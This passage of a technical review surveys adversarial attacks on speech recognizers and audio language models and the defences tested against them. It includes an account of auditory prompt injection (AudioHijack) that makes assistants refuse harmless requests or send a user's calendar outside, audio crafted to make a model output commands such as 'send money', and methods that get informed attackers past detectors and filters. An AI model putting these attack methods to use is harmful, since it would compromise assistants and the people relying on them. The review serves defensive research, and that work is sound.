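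Other experiments suggest that the decoder alone provides little protection. Speech2Text and the two SpeechBrain recognizers also have attention decoders, which contain an internal language model, but noise computed on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT gave them WERs of 63% to 91% at about a third of the amplitude that Xie and colleagues used. Attacks can therefore transfer from CTC models to attention models. However, the decoders in these experiments were trained on far less text than Whisper's, and the noise covered the whole recording.

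Whisper small's own decoder also could not repair the damage from a white-box attack. PGD raised the model's WER to 61.5% with noise at 40 dB, a tenth of the amplitude in *Hearing the Unspoken*. The decoder might still fix a few damaged words surrounded by clean speech. But Xie and colleagues do not report how much the noise changed the encoder's output, and if it hardly changed, the decoder had nothing to repair.

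M-CTC and the versions of wav2vec 2.0 without pretraining also resisted transferred targeted attacks. These models use CTC, so the decoder isn't needed to explain why such attacks fail to transfer. A direct test of the decoder's role would be to train a CTC layer on Whisper's frozen encoder and give it the same noise. If the CTC transcripts were badly wrong while Whisper's stayed correct, the decoder would be the source of Whisper's robustness.

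The attacks may also have been too weak. Xie and colleagues did not optimize noise for each recording before testing transfer to Whisper, whereas Olivier, Abdullah and Raj had done so for their own targets. None of the generators Xie and colleagues used had trained on an encoder-decoder, and they suggest adding Whisper to the source models in future work.

### Attacking the encoder instead of the transcript

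Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, did include part of Whisper among their source models. Many newer recognizers connect a speech encoder to a large language model. The encoder, or speech tokenizer, converts the sound into vectors or discrete units that the language model can read. The team set out to corrupt these representations without aiming at any transcript:

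$$\min_\delta\;\lambda_{\text{sem}}\sum_{k}\text{cos}\big(f_k(x),\,f_k(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda_{\text{psy}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{psy}}(x,\delta) + \lambda_2\|\delta\|_2$$

Each $f_k$ converts a recording into a representation, and the cosine is highest when the clean and attacked representations point the same way. The representations came from Whisper's encoder, HuBERT, the speech tokenizer S3Tokenizer, and a standard set of hand-designed frequency features. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{psy}}$ penalizes noise louder than the speech can mask, and the $\lambda$ values are fixed weights. The attack, T-SemAttack, ran for 500 steps per recording and took about 22 seconds for each second of audio.

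The team tested it on two English datasets and one Chinese one. The next table averages the results over all three:

| Recognizer | Used to compute the noise? | Clean WER | Attacked WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Yes, its encoder | 2.0% | 115.5% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | No | 1.7% | 104.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | No | 2.4% | 51.9% |
| iFlytek | No | 2.4% | 46.8% |
| Fun-ASR | No | 1.2% | 45.5% |
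| FireRed-ASR | No | 3.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR | No | 1.4% | 27.9% |
| Doubao | No | 2.5% | 18.7% |

The attacker used Whisper's encoder, so Whisper's figure does not measure transfer. Zhang and colleagues' published averages include Whisper and, for English, HuBERT. Without these two, the average WER over the other seven recognizers was 40.6% and 60.2% on the English datasets and 42.5% on the Chinese one. Random noise of similar or slightly greater strength gave averages of 3.6%, 4.9% and 4.1%, respectively.

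The attack therefore transfers to commercial systems whose weights are private, though very unevenly. Qwen3-ASR and VibeVoice-ASR are both public models that the team left out of the computation, and their error rates differ by a factor of nearly four. The study doesn't explain this gap or establish how closely each target's encoder is related to the source models. In a separate test, the WER of Qwen2-Audio rose from 3% to 97% on one English dataset, but its encoder comes from Whisper, so the attacker had in effect used a closely related model.

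Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a strong language model can seldom recover the words from damaged audio once the encoder's output is badly wrong.

The noise had more than four times the amplitude of the noise in the experiment on pretrained models, with an SNR of 16 to 18 dB rather than 30 dB. Twenty listeners gave the attacked recordings an average of 3.0 out of 5 for quality and 4.3 for how well they could follow the words. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to the background sound of a café and do not claim that it is imperceptible. It might pass for ordinary background noise in an uploaded recording that already sounds poor, but not in a clean studio recording.

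To explain the transfer, the researchers extracted the noise direction that the source models had most in common. On 30 recordings, noise in this direction alone gave HuBERT a WER of 155%. The full attack gave 192%, and the noise left after removing the shared direction gave 26%. This fits the idea that models with similar features share weaknesses. But HuBERT was one of the source models, so the test doesn't show that the shared direction is what fools unseen recognizers.

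### A tokenizer trained to resist

Zhang and colleagues also built a more robust tokenizer, ROSETok. They first trained it on about 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added, teaching it to reconstruct the clean sound and to match the Whisper encoder's representation of the clean recording. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings altered by T-SemAttack.

The test of how much meaning survived was whether a small language model connected to each tokenizer could identify spoken commands. StableToken, an earlier tokenizer designed to withstand noise, scored 96.7 on clean speech, 95.4 with random noise and 35.0 under T-SemAttack. ROSETok scored 92.7 on clean speech and 77.9 under attack, up from 62.4 before it was fine-tuned on attacked recordings.

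The test uses the same attack and source models that produced ROSETok's training examples. The team did not report an attack optimized against ROSETok itself, although its encoder is differentiable and an attacker could add it to the source models. Since a surrogate nearly doubled the error rate of models defended by TransferBreaker, ROSETok's score against an informed attacker could be much lower. The test also covers only a limited set of spoken commands, so it does not show how accurately a full recognizer built on ROSETok would transcribe attacked speech.

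## Playing adversarial sound through a loudspeaker

In almost all the attacks described so far, the attacker gave the recognizer an altered file, so every sample arrived exactly as computed. To attack someone else's phone or smart speaker, an attacker usually has to play the sound aloud, and the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change it.

In 2025, researchers played adversarial noise on a laptop and recorded it on a phone. The recording made an audio language model output "Hey Qwen" every time. Changing the recording's sample rate by 20% stopped the attack completely. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on Whisper itself.

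### What a room does to a waveform

Loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Echoes off walls and furniture also reach the microphone, later and weaker than the direct sound. *AS2T* (2022), an attack on systems that identify speakers, lists both effects among the reasons an adversarial sound can fail when played through a loudspeaker. The microphone also picks up other noise in the room.

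*Imperio* models the journey as a convolution. With background noise $n$ included, the recording $z$ is

$$z = h * (x+\delta) + n, \qquad (h*x)_k = \sum_j h_j\,x_{k-j}$$

Here $h$ is the impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Suppose one reflection travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound and arrives at half its strength. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so this echo arrives 10 milliseconds late, or 160 samples at Whisper's 16 kHz sampling rate. Each recorded sample is then the current sample of the played audio plus half of the sample 160 positions earlier.

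The echo also changes the balance of frequencies. A 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly ten cycles in 10 milliseconds, so the echo reinforces it and raises its amplitude by half. If the phone moves and the extra distance the reflection travels grows by 17 centimetres, the echo arrives half a cycle later and cuts the tone's amplitude by half instead.

Speech passes through the same filter, but recognizers can tolerate this because they are trained on speech recorded in many rooms. The perturbation is more sensitive to filtering because the attacker has aligned it with the gradient of the loss. After playback, it becomes $h*\delta$, which may point in quite a different direction.

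The attacker also loses control of timing. In a file, the noise starts at a known sample, but a phone may start recording at any moment. The noise can then fall on different words, and the recognizer's frame boundaries can cut it in different places.

### Searching over many rooms

An attacker who knows the room could include its impulse response in the calculation. Qin and colleagues assumed only that the attacker knows what kinds of rooms are likely. They optimized the perturbation for the average over those rooms, a method called expectation over transformation:

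$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y'\big)\Big]$$

Here $y'$ is the target sentence, and $t$ is a distortion drawn at random from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$. In their experiment, $t$ convolved the audio with the impulse response of a simulated room. The simulator computed this response from the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes take to die away.

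The search draws a new room at each step and follows the gradient for that room, because it cannot compute the average over every possible room. Over many steps, changes that help in most rooms accumulate, while those that help in one room and hurt in another cancel out. This leaves the attacker with fewer useful changes, so the perturbation generally has to be louder. Qin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and imperceptibility.

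The method optimizes the perturbation only for distortions that $\mathcal{T}$ includes. If $\mathcal{T}$ simulates only echoes, it doesn't cover the distortion from a cheap loudspeaker or the noise of a street.

Attacks through a loudspeaker had mixed success before large transformers. Qin and colleagues succeeded only in simulated rooms and wrote that they had not fully achieved a physical attack. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) attacked DeepSpeech through the air, but according to Qin and colleagues, only with phrases of two or three words, and in one case the perturbation was louder than the original audio. *CommanderSong* also worked through the air, but *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) points out that it required access to the loudspeaker and the victim's hardware. *Devil's Whisper*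 (2020) attacked commercial speech recognition devices without access to their weights. Abdullah and colleagues list it as working both from files and through the air, using about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours.

Adversarial sounds that work over the air are still difficult to hide from listeners. Protopopov (2026) writes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can typically hear such attacks. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about attacks on commercial recognizers in a presentation for the machine learning conference ICML, citing listening tests of two earlier attacks. In one, only 10.78% of listeners thought the audio sounded normal, and in the other, 46% could identify the hidden commands.

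### A laptop, a phone and Qwen2-Audio

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tested physical attacks on Qwen2-Audio, the language model with an encoder based on Whisper large-v3. They had access to the model's weights. They played their sounds on an HP Chromebook, recorded them on an iPhone 15, and gave the recordings to the model as files.

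The targeted attack used noise without any speech to try to make the model output one of three phrases: "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". When the team fed the noise directly to the model, the attack succeeded every time for all three phrases, whether the noise lasted two or four seconds and whether it peaked at a hundredth or a tenth of full scale.

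For the physical test, the team used four-second noises with the higher limit. They used the same kind of objective as Qin and colleagues but did not simulate rooms. Their distortions were time shifts, random noise, and SpecAugment, a training technique that erases random bands of frequencies. The next table gives the success rate through the air for each combination they tried:

| Distortions included in the search | Success through the air |
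|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and random noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and erased frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Erasing frequency bands made the search succeed, probably because it stops the noise from depending on a narrow band that the laptop's speaker or the phone's microphone might weaken. Every successful search also included time shifts, so the results don't show whether erasing bands would be enough alone. An attacker doesn't need a realistic simulation of the room, at least in this set-up.

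The 100% success rate is uncertain because Sadasivan and colleagues scored only ten outputs for each setting, generated with different random seeds. Even if the ten outputs count as independent trials, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 69% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). More importantly, a new seed changes how the model picks its words, not the room, the distance or the devices. They don't report how far apart the laptop and phone were or how many rooms they used.

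The team also does not say which phrase the table covers. In the follow-up tests where they name the phrase, it is always "Hey Qwen", the shortest. The evidence that audio played through the air can make the assistant send money or delete calendar events is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can wake the assistant.

An attack also counted as successful if the phrase simply appeared in the model's output. No voice assistant acted on it, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out wake-word detectors and password checks. People in the room might also notice the noise. The limit of a tenth of full scale applies to the audio file, but the loudness in the room depends on the laptop's volume. The team does not report that volume and ran no listening test.

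When the team replaced the default system instruction with one that told the model to ignore background noise, the physical attack still produced "Hey Qwen" every time.

### Small changes that stop the recording

Sadasivan and colleagues then altered the audio before giving it to the model. They did this both to the computed file and to the iPhone's recording of it, again with "Hey Qwen" as the target:

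| Change to the audio | Success, original file | Success, phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate multiplied by 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25%, 50% or 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression at 12 kilobits per second or less | 0% | 0% |

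EnCodec is a neural network that compresses audio. The noise reduction used spectral gating, which turns down frequencies whose level stays below a threshold.

Playback seems to have already changed the noise about as much as the attack could tolerate, which would explain why a further change stopped the attack on the recording but not on the original file. Noise reduction at 75% had no effect, however, so the recording was not equally sensitive to every change.

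A defensive filter that fails against a digital attack may still work against the same attack played through a loudspeaker. Testing on audio files alone would miss this.

Raising the sample rate should not remove anything from the sound, so the recording's failure at 1.2 suggests that the model received the audio as if it still had its normal rate. Speech would then sound slower and lower in pitch. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report how this or any other change in the table affects the transcription of ordinary speech.

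The attacker in these tests did not prepare for the countermeasures, but the team warns that an adaptive attacker could. For example, a noise computed without time shifts failed when the team shifted it, while one computed with shifts kept working. An attacker could similarly include resampling or noise reduction among the distortions used to compute the noise. The study doesn't test whether one noise could still work after both these changes and playback through a loudspeaker.

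### Disrupting a user's speech

The untargeted attack comes closest to a physical test on Whisper, because the team computed the noise using only the encoder. The search looked for one noise that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $E$ is the encoder. At each step, the team left a random half of the output values out of the objective so that the search could not concentrate on a few of them. The team computed the noise on 100 four-second LibriSpeech clips and tested it digitally on 2,000.

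Adversarial sound with peaks at a tenth of full scale gave a WER of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar size. At a hundredth of full scale, the WER was 28% for adversarial sound and 21% for random noise. The team measured these rates against the model's own transcripts of the clean clips. Random noise gave the same rate at both levels, so part of that 21% probably comes from differences in wording, such as the phrase "The transcript is:", which the model sometimes adds in the published examples.

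For the physical version, the team recorded 25 LibriSpeech clips with the noise playing and generated four outputs from each. It reports perplexity instead of WER:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of the $n$ tokens it wrote. A perplexity of 14 is what a model would score if it gave every token a probability of 1/14. The average was about 1 without noise, 3 with random noise and 14 with the computed noise. In one example, "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino."

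Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty rather than its word errors, so the figures show that the attack still affected the model when played through a loudspeaker, but not how much it damaged the transcripts. The Chromebook also seems to have played both the speech and the noise. In a real attack, a person would speak close to the phone while the noise came from elsewhere, so the two would differ in echo and their relative loudness would change.

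### Whisper itself

The experiment suggests that a sound played through a loudspeaker could disrupt Whisper's encoder, but it didn't test all of Whisper. Whisper's decoder is different from Qwen2-Audio's, and Qwen2-Audio's developers may have changed the encoder's weights in further training.

Olivier and Raj wrote in 2022 that applying their attacks over the air to live speech was not feasible at the time, but they thought methods from physical attacks on other recognizers might also work on Whisper.

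The published results for muting Whisper, delaying its end token, fooling its language detector and making it translate instead of transcribe all come from digital files. They apply directly to uploaded recordings, where the attacker supplies the file, but they don't show that playing a noise in a meeting room could produce an empty transcript.

### The voice assistant attack reported in May 2026

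In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered audio files and gave them directly to the models. The attack drew wide attention online in May 2026. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* described a podcast or video playing in the background and taking over a smart speaker or a phone's assistant, which the paper did not test.

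The AudioHijack attack applies when a user asks an assistant about a recording from someone else, such as a song or a meeting. The attacker alters the recording without knowing what the user will ask. In tests on 13 open models, the average success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The kinds tested ranged from refusing a harmless request to sending the user's calendar to an outside address.

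AudioHijack does use room echo, but for concealment. It divides the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each with its own computed filter, starting from the impulse response of a room. With $\hat x$ for the altered recording and $h_0$ for that response, the penalty in the objective is

$$\big\|\hat x - h_0 * x\big\|_2$$

This keeps the result close to what the original would sound like in that room. Qin and colleagues used echoes as random distortions that the attack had to work despite, whereas here the attack is in the echo itself. Playing the file aloud in a real room would add a second echo that the search did not include.

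The claim that people can't hear the attack also lacks a direct test, because the study involved no human subjects. Its evidence on sound quality comes from computed measures. For speech, the average SNR was 29 dB, but Chen and colleagues measured it against the recording with the room's echo already added, so the figure doesn't count the echo as noise.

The team also attacked three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral through their programming interfaces, using only files that had already worked on an open model. On the two agents most similar to the open models, the success rate ranged from 52% to 98%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. On the third, which had a larger language model, it ranged from 14% to 65%.

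A test on long recordings applies to the podcast scenario only if the user gives the assistant the file. In 58% of trials, altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip made Google's small Gemma-3n model respond that it couldn't hear the audio. Altering 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%.

In a statement quoted by Futurism, Microsoft said the study was based on "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". Chen and colleagues likewise list the lack of tests on integrated platforms and devices as a limitation, and leave phones and smart speakers to future work.

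## Defences that alter the audio or the computation

An operator who cannot retrain Whisper can change the audio before it reaches the model or change the model's arithmetic. Adding random noise to every recording cut Whisper base's WER under PGD at 40 dB from 80.4% to 21.4%, but almost tripled its errors on clean speech.

How to interpret such a figure depends on whether the attacker knew about the defence. An attacker unaware of it computes the perturbation on the recognizer alone, while an informed attacker runs an adaptive attack on the defence and the recognizer together.

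### Random noise before recognition

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample. This noise is much louder than the perturbation it has to counter. In speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation at 40 dB has an amplitude of 0.0005, and noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ is 40 times as large. Whisper copes fairly well with white noise, so Olivier and Raj expected the defence to suit it. They tried it on the base model:

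| Noise added | No attack | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| $\sigma = 0.02$ | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| $\sigma = 0.03$ | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

With the louder noise, the attack at 40 dB added 8.9 points to the WER instead of 11.8, but the noise itself caused so many errors that the total WER was higher.

Olivier and Raj checked this only briefly, on one model, and do not say whether their PGD attack accounted for the random noise. An attacker who averaged the gradient over many noisy copies might do more damage, so these figures are best treated as results against an attacker unaware of the noise.

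### Why the guarantee covers only bounded energy

Smoothing is unusual among defences because it comes with a proof. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted it from image classification. Suppose that with noise added to a recording $x$, the recognizer's transcript stays within a chosen WER of some sentence with probability $p > 0.5$. The same then holds with probability above one half for the altered recording $x+\delta$, as long as

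$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\Big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

In the proof, adding the noise turns each recording into a distribution over possible inputs. The distributions for $x$ and $x+\delta$ have the same spherically symmetric shape and their centres are $\|\delta\|_2$ apart, so their overlap depends only on the ratio of $\|\delta\|_2$ to $\sigma$, whatever the direction of $\delta$. If they overlap enough, an outcome that is very likely under one distribution must still be more likely than not under the other.

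The guarantee holds only up to a fixed $\|\delta\|_2$, which depends on the perturbation's total energy, not on how audible it is. A short, loud burst or a faint room echo can exceed this limit. Inserting a sound before the speech shifts every later sample, which also makes $\|\delta\|_2$ large.

The limit is also very tight. A ten-second recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05 has a norm of $0.05 \times \sqrt{160{,}000} = 20$, so a perturbation at 40 dB has a norm of 0.2. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is only 0.047, which corresponds to a perturbation at about 53 dB. The improvement on Whisper at 35 and 40 dB is therefore an experimental result that the proof doesn't explain. Estimating $p$ with useful confidence also takes thousands of runs per recording, which Olivier and Raj consider an open problem for large recognizers.

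The guarantee also applies only to the representation that receives the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that adding noise to the waveform supports a different claim from adding it to computed features, even if the certified radius is the same number.

### Sixteen noisy transcripts and a vote

An image classifier can run on many noisy copies of a picture and return the most common label. This method fails for speech recognition because there are too many possible transcripts. In Olivier and Raj's 2021 experiments, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts.

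They therefore voted on words instead of sentences, using an older method called ROVER. It lines up the transcripts by when each word was spoken and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose three noisy copies give "turn of the alarm", "turn off the arm" and "burn off the alarm". Every transcript is wrong, but the vote returns "turn off the alarm". The complete defence makes 16 noisy copies of the audio, filters some of the noise out of each, transcribes them and takes the vote.

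On a transformer with an attention decoder, noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ raised the clean WER from 5.7% to 35%, and the filter and the vote reduced it to 15%. With half as much noise, the clean WER was 12% without the filter and the vote and 8.1% with them.

Olivier and Raj used an informed attacker. It averaged the gradient over 16 random draws of the noise and treated the filter as if it passed the audio through unchanged. They ran the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack only on DeepSpeech 2:

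| Defence on DeepSpeech 2 | Clean WER | SNR at which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Noise ($\sigma = 0.01$), filter and vote | 17% | 10 dB |
| Noise ($\sigma = 0.02$), filter and vote | 31% | 5 dB |

With the defence in place, the attack still produced nearly all of the target sentence in every case, but the attacker needed 7 to 13 times the amplitude, which makes the noise easy to hear. The defence also caused two to four times as many errors on clean speech, although fine-tuning the recognizer on noisy speech reduced this increase.

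Żelasko and colleagues tested noise without a vote, against an attacker who did not know about the defence. The noise protected DeepSpeech 2 from a targeted attack far better than it protected their transformer. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the WER against the attacker's sentence rose from 5% to 80% on DeepSpeech 2, but only from 4% to 25% on the transformer. The attack on the transformer started from a much looser noise limit, which may explain the difference.

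### Rebuilding the waveform

Żelasko and colleagues also tried a defence that reduces each recording to a Mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in each frequency band over time. A neural network called a vocoder then generates a new waveform from the spectrogram. The vocoder was trained on ordinary speech, so it should reproduce the speech better than the perturbation.

The defence slightly reduced accuracy on clean recordings, raising the transformer's WER from 4.4% to 5.3% and DeepSpeech 2's from 10.9% to 14.1%. An attacker unaware of the defence could no longer make either model output a chosen sentence, although 37% of the transformer's words and 48% of DeepSpeech 2's were still wrong under attack.

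The team then let the attacker compute gradients through the vocoder as well. They did this only on DeepSpeech 2, in a version trained with random noise, because attacking the transformer took too much computation:

| Attack | Attacker unaware of the vocoder | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 0.001 | 31.4% | 44.2% |
| PGD, limit 0.01 | 32.1% | 76.7% |
| Targeted, WER against the real words | 37.2% | 97.6% |
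| Targeted, WER against the attacker's sentence | 102.4% | 93.0% |

The informed attacker could corrupt the transcript but could not make the model output the chosen sentence. Żelasko and colleagues conclude that a vocoder is a useful countermeasure. This result may not hold up, because the targeted search had at most 125 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 on an undefended model.

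### Diffusion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in small steps. A defender can add a little noise to a recording to try to mask the adversarial perturbation, then use the model to remove the noise. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced this method for audio as AudioPure. The paper also used the diffusion model as the denoising stage of randomized smoothing, which usually gave stronger certified robustness than smoothing without the model.

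Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues applied the method to whole sentences in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024). They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against DeepSpeech on 900 recordings, with an attacker unaware of the defence. Two diffusion steps reduced the attack's success rate to zero, from between 71% and 94% depending on sentence length.

On clean recordings of three seconds or more, the character error rate more than doubled, from 14% to between 33% and 35%. Attacked recordings remained poorly transcribed, with 54% to 60% of their characters wrong.

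Two diffusion steps add about as much noise as the smoothing experiment on Whisper did. The noise variances of the first two steps are roughly 0.0001 and 0.0002, which give a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0003} \approx 0.017$. The two defences differ mainly in what happens after the noise is added, so an attacker could prepare for diffusion much as they would for smoothing, by averaging gradients over many random runs. Kühne and colleagues did not test this.

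### Neural audio codecs

A neural codec compresses speech into a short list of codes and reconstructs the sound from them. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) used three codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) to preprocess audio for Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0.

These codecs quantize in stages. The first stage replaces the encoder's vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. Each later stage does the same to the remainder from the stage before. A codec with few codebooks loses speech detail, while one with many preserves the perturbation along with the speech, so one might expect an intermediate number to work best.

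When the attacker was unaware of the defence, neural codecs reduced Whisper's errors more than MP3 and Opus did. A PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.001 gave Whisper a WER of 38.5%. EnCodec and DAC with six codebooks reduced this to 10.5% and 11.1% respectively, and Mimi with 32 codebooks reduced it to 8.9%. MP3 and Opus reduced it only to between 19% and 20%.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry, like rounding, leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The first informed attack sidestepped this by pretending that the codec returns its input unchanged. With a limit of 0.005, five times as high, it gave WERs of only 7.0% to 7.1% for all three codecs. An attacker with more information and more room had done less damage than the unaware one, a typical sign of misleading gradients. (The figure does suggest that the codecs cost little on clean speech, where Whisper's WER without a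 codec was 5.3%.)

Prescott and colleagues therefore built a better attack. While computing the perturbation, they replaced the choice of one codebook entry with a weighted average of all of them:

$$\tilde Q(r) = \sum_j w_j\, e_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r - e_j\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r - e_\ell\|_2^2/\tau)}$$

Here $r$ is the vector to quantize and the $e_j$ are the codebook entries. The average blends many entries when $\tau$ is large and puts almost all the weight on the nearest one when $\tau$ is small. The search gradually lowers $\tau$, so the average approaches the entry the codec selects. The final test uses the unmodified codec.

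This attack did substantially more damage when the defence used a low or middle number of codebooks, and the middle setting lost most of its advantage. The result also casts doubt on other evaluations that skip a processing step when computing the gradient, including the one in Olivier and Raj's 2021 paper, although a noise filter distorts the gradient less abruptly than a codebook does.

### Varying the numerical precision

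*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the audio unchanged and varies how precisely the recognizer rounds numbers. For each recording, the defence picks at random among three formats that common hardware supports, one 32-bit and two coarser 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16). The rounding differences hardly affect the recognition of ordinary speech, but they may stop a finely tuned perturbation from working.

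The defence barely changes Whisper's clean WER, which is 2.0% to 2.1% in every format. The WER of a recurrent attention model rose more, from 2.9% to 3.8% in the worst case.

The defence gives modest protection even against an attacker who does not know about it. Whisper still output the attacker's exact sentence in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the format the team used to train and attack it. The defence draws the attacker's own format one time in three, and the attack then works almost every time. The team compared the transcripts only with the attacker's sentence, so a failed attack does not mean that Whisper recovered the real words.

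An informed attacker adds up the losses in all three formats. On three German CTC models, this attack produced the exact target sentence every time. The noise was 1 to 2 dB louder than before, and part of that increase may be due to running the search for 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

### Detecting an attack

An operator can also try to detect attacked recordings and reject them. Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

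Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, look at how certain the recognizer is. At each output step $t$ it assigns a probability $p^{(t)}(i)$ to every token $i$, and the entropy

$$H(p^{(t)}) = -\sum_i p^{(t)}(i)\,\log p^{(t)}(i)$$

is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Attacked recordings tend to have higher entropy, perhaps because the attacker's search makes the noise as quiet as it can while the target token still wins. DistriBlock averages measures like this over the recording and flags values that are unusual for harmless speech. The operator can set the threshold to keep false alarms rare. Against unaware attackers, the average AUROC was 0.99 when the harmless recordings were clean and 0.97 when they were noisy.

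An informed attacker can add a penalty that keeps the entropy or a similar measure near its normal value. In the 2023 study, such attacks still produced the target sentence, but they needed very loud noise. The SNR averaged over short frames fell from 28 to 2 dB on an English transformer and from 21 to −12 dB on a German wav2vec 2.0 model. The 2026 study of numerical precision also attacked DistriBlock on German wav2vec 2.0 models, and there the SNR stayed at about 15 dB while the detector's AUROC dropped to about 0.69. The two attacks targeted different measures (the median probability in 2023 and the entropy in 2026), so the loudness of the noise needed seems to depend heavily on which measure the detector uses.

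Combining the entropies from all three numerical formats raised the noise to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. The detector then did no better than guessing, but a person would easily hear noise that loud.

Other detectors transcribe a recording twice, before and after altering it, and flag it if the transcripts differ too much. *WaveGuard* (2021) tested several alterations against an attacker who knew the defence. Simple alterations failed against perturbations too small to hear. Those that rebuild the sound from a compact description modelled on hearing forced the attacker to use audible noise.

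Kühne and colleagues used their diffusion model to alter the audio. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, it caught 94% to 98% of attacked recordings but also flagged 19% to 24% of harmless ones. If one upload in a thousand were an attack, a platform would get over 200 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Four defences on Whisper small

Liao and colleagues compared several of these defences on Whisper small, using LibriSpeech and attackers unaware of any of them. They used WaveGuard to clean the audio rather than to flag it, and took a vote over the numerical formats. The table gives the WER:

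| Defence | No attack | PGD | Stronger PGD variant | Muting sound | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| Vote over formats | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

AudioPure appears to defend very well against plain PGD. A stronger variant of PGD, which also uses gradients from nearby points, caused five times as many errors as plain PGD, even though it used no knowledge of the defence. Voting over formats gave almost no protection against any but the weakest attacks.

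The feature attack is Liao and colleagues' own. It converts the speech into the internal features of another network, WavLM, changes those by at most 10% of their overall size, and turns the result back into sound with a vocoder. With $E$ for WavLM's encoder and $V$ for the vocoder, the altered recording is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|$$

This attack creates an entirely new waveform, so a defence that removes faint added noise has little to remove. Limits on added noise don't apply to it either, so its figures are not comparable with those for PGD at equal loudness.

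### The evidence ranked by attacker

The next table puts the results from the best-informed attackers first:

| Attacker | Defence | Recognizer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, with gradients through the defence or a close approximation | Vocoder | DeepSpeech 2 | Transcript destroyed, chosen sentence not produced |
| | Neural codecs | Whisper base, wav2vec 2.0 | Best setting largely lost its advantage |
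| | Random numerical format | German CTC models | Chosen sentence produced every time |
| | DistriBlock detector | CTC and attention models | Chosen sentence produced, with louder noise |
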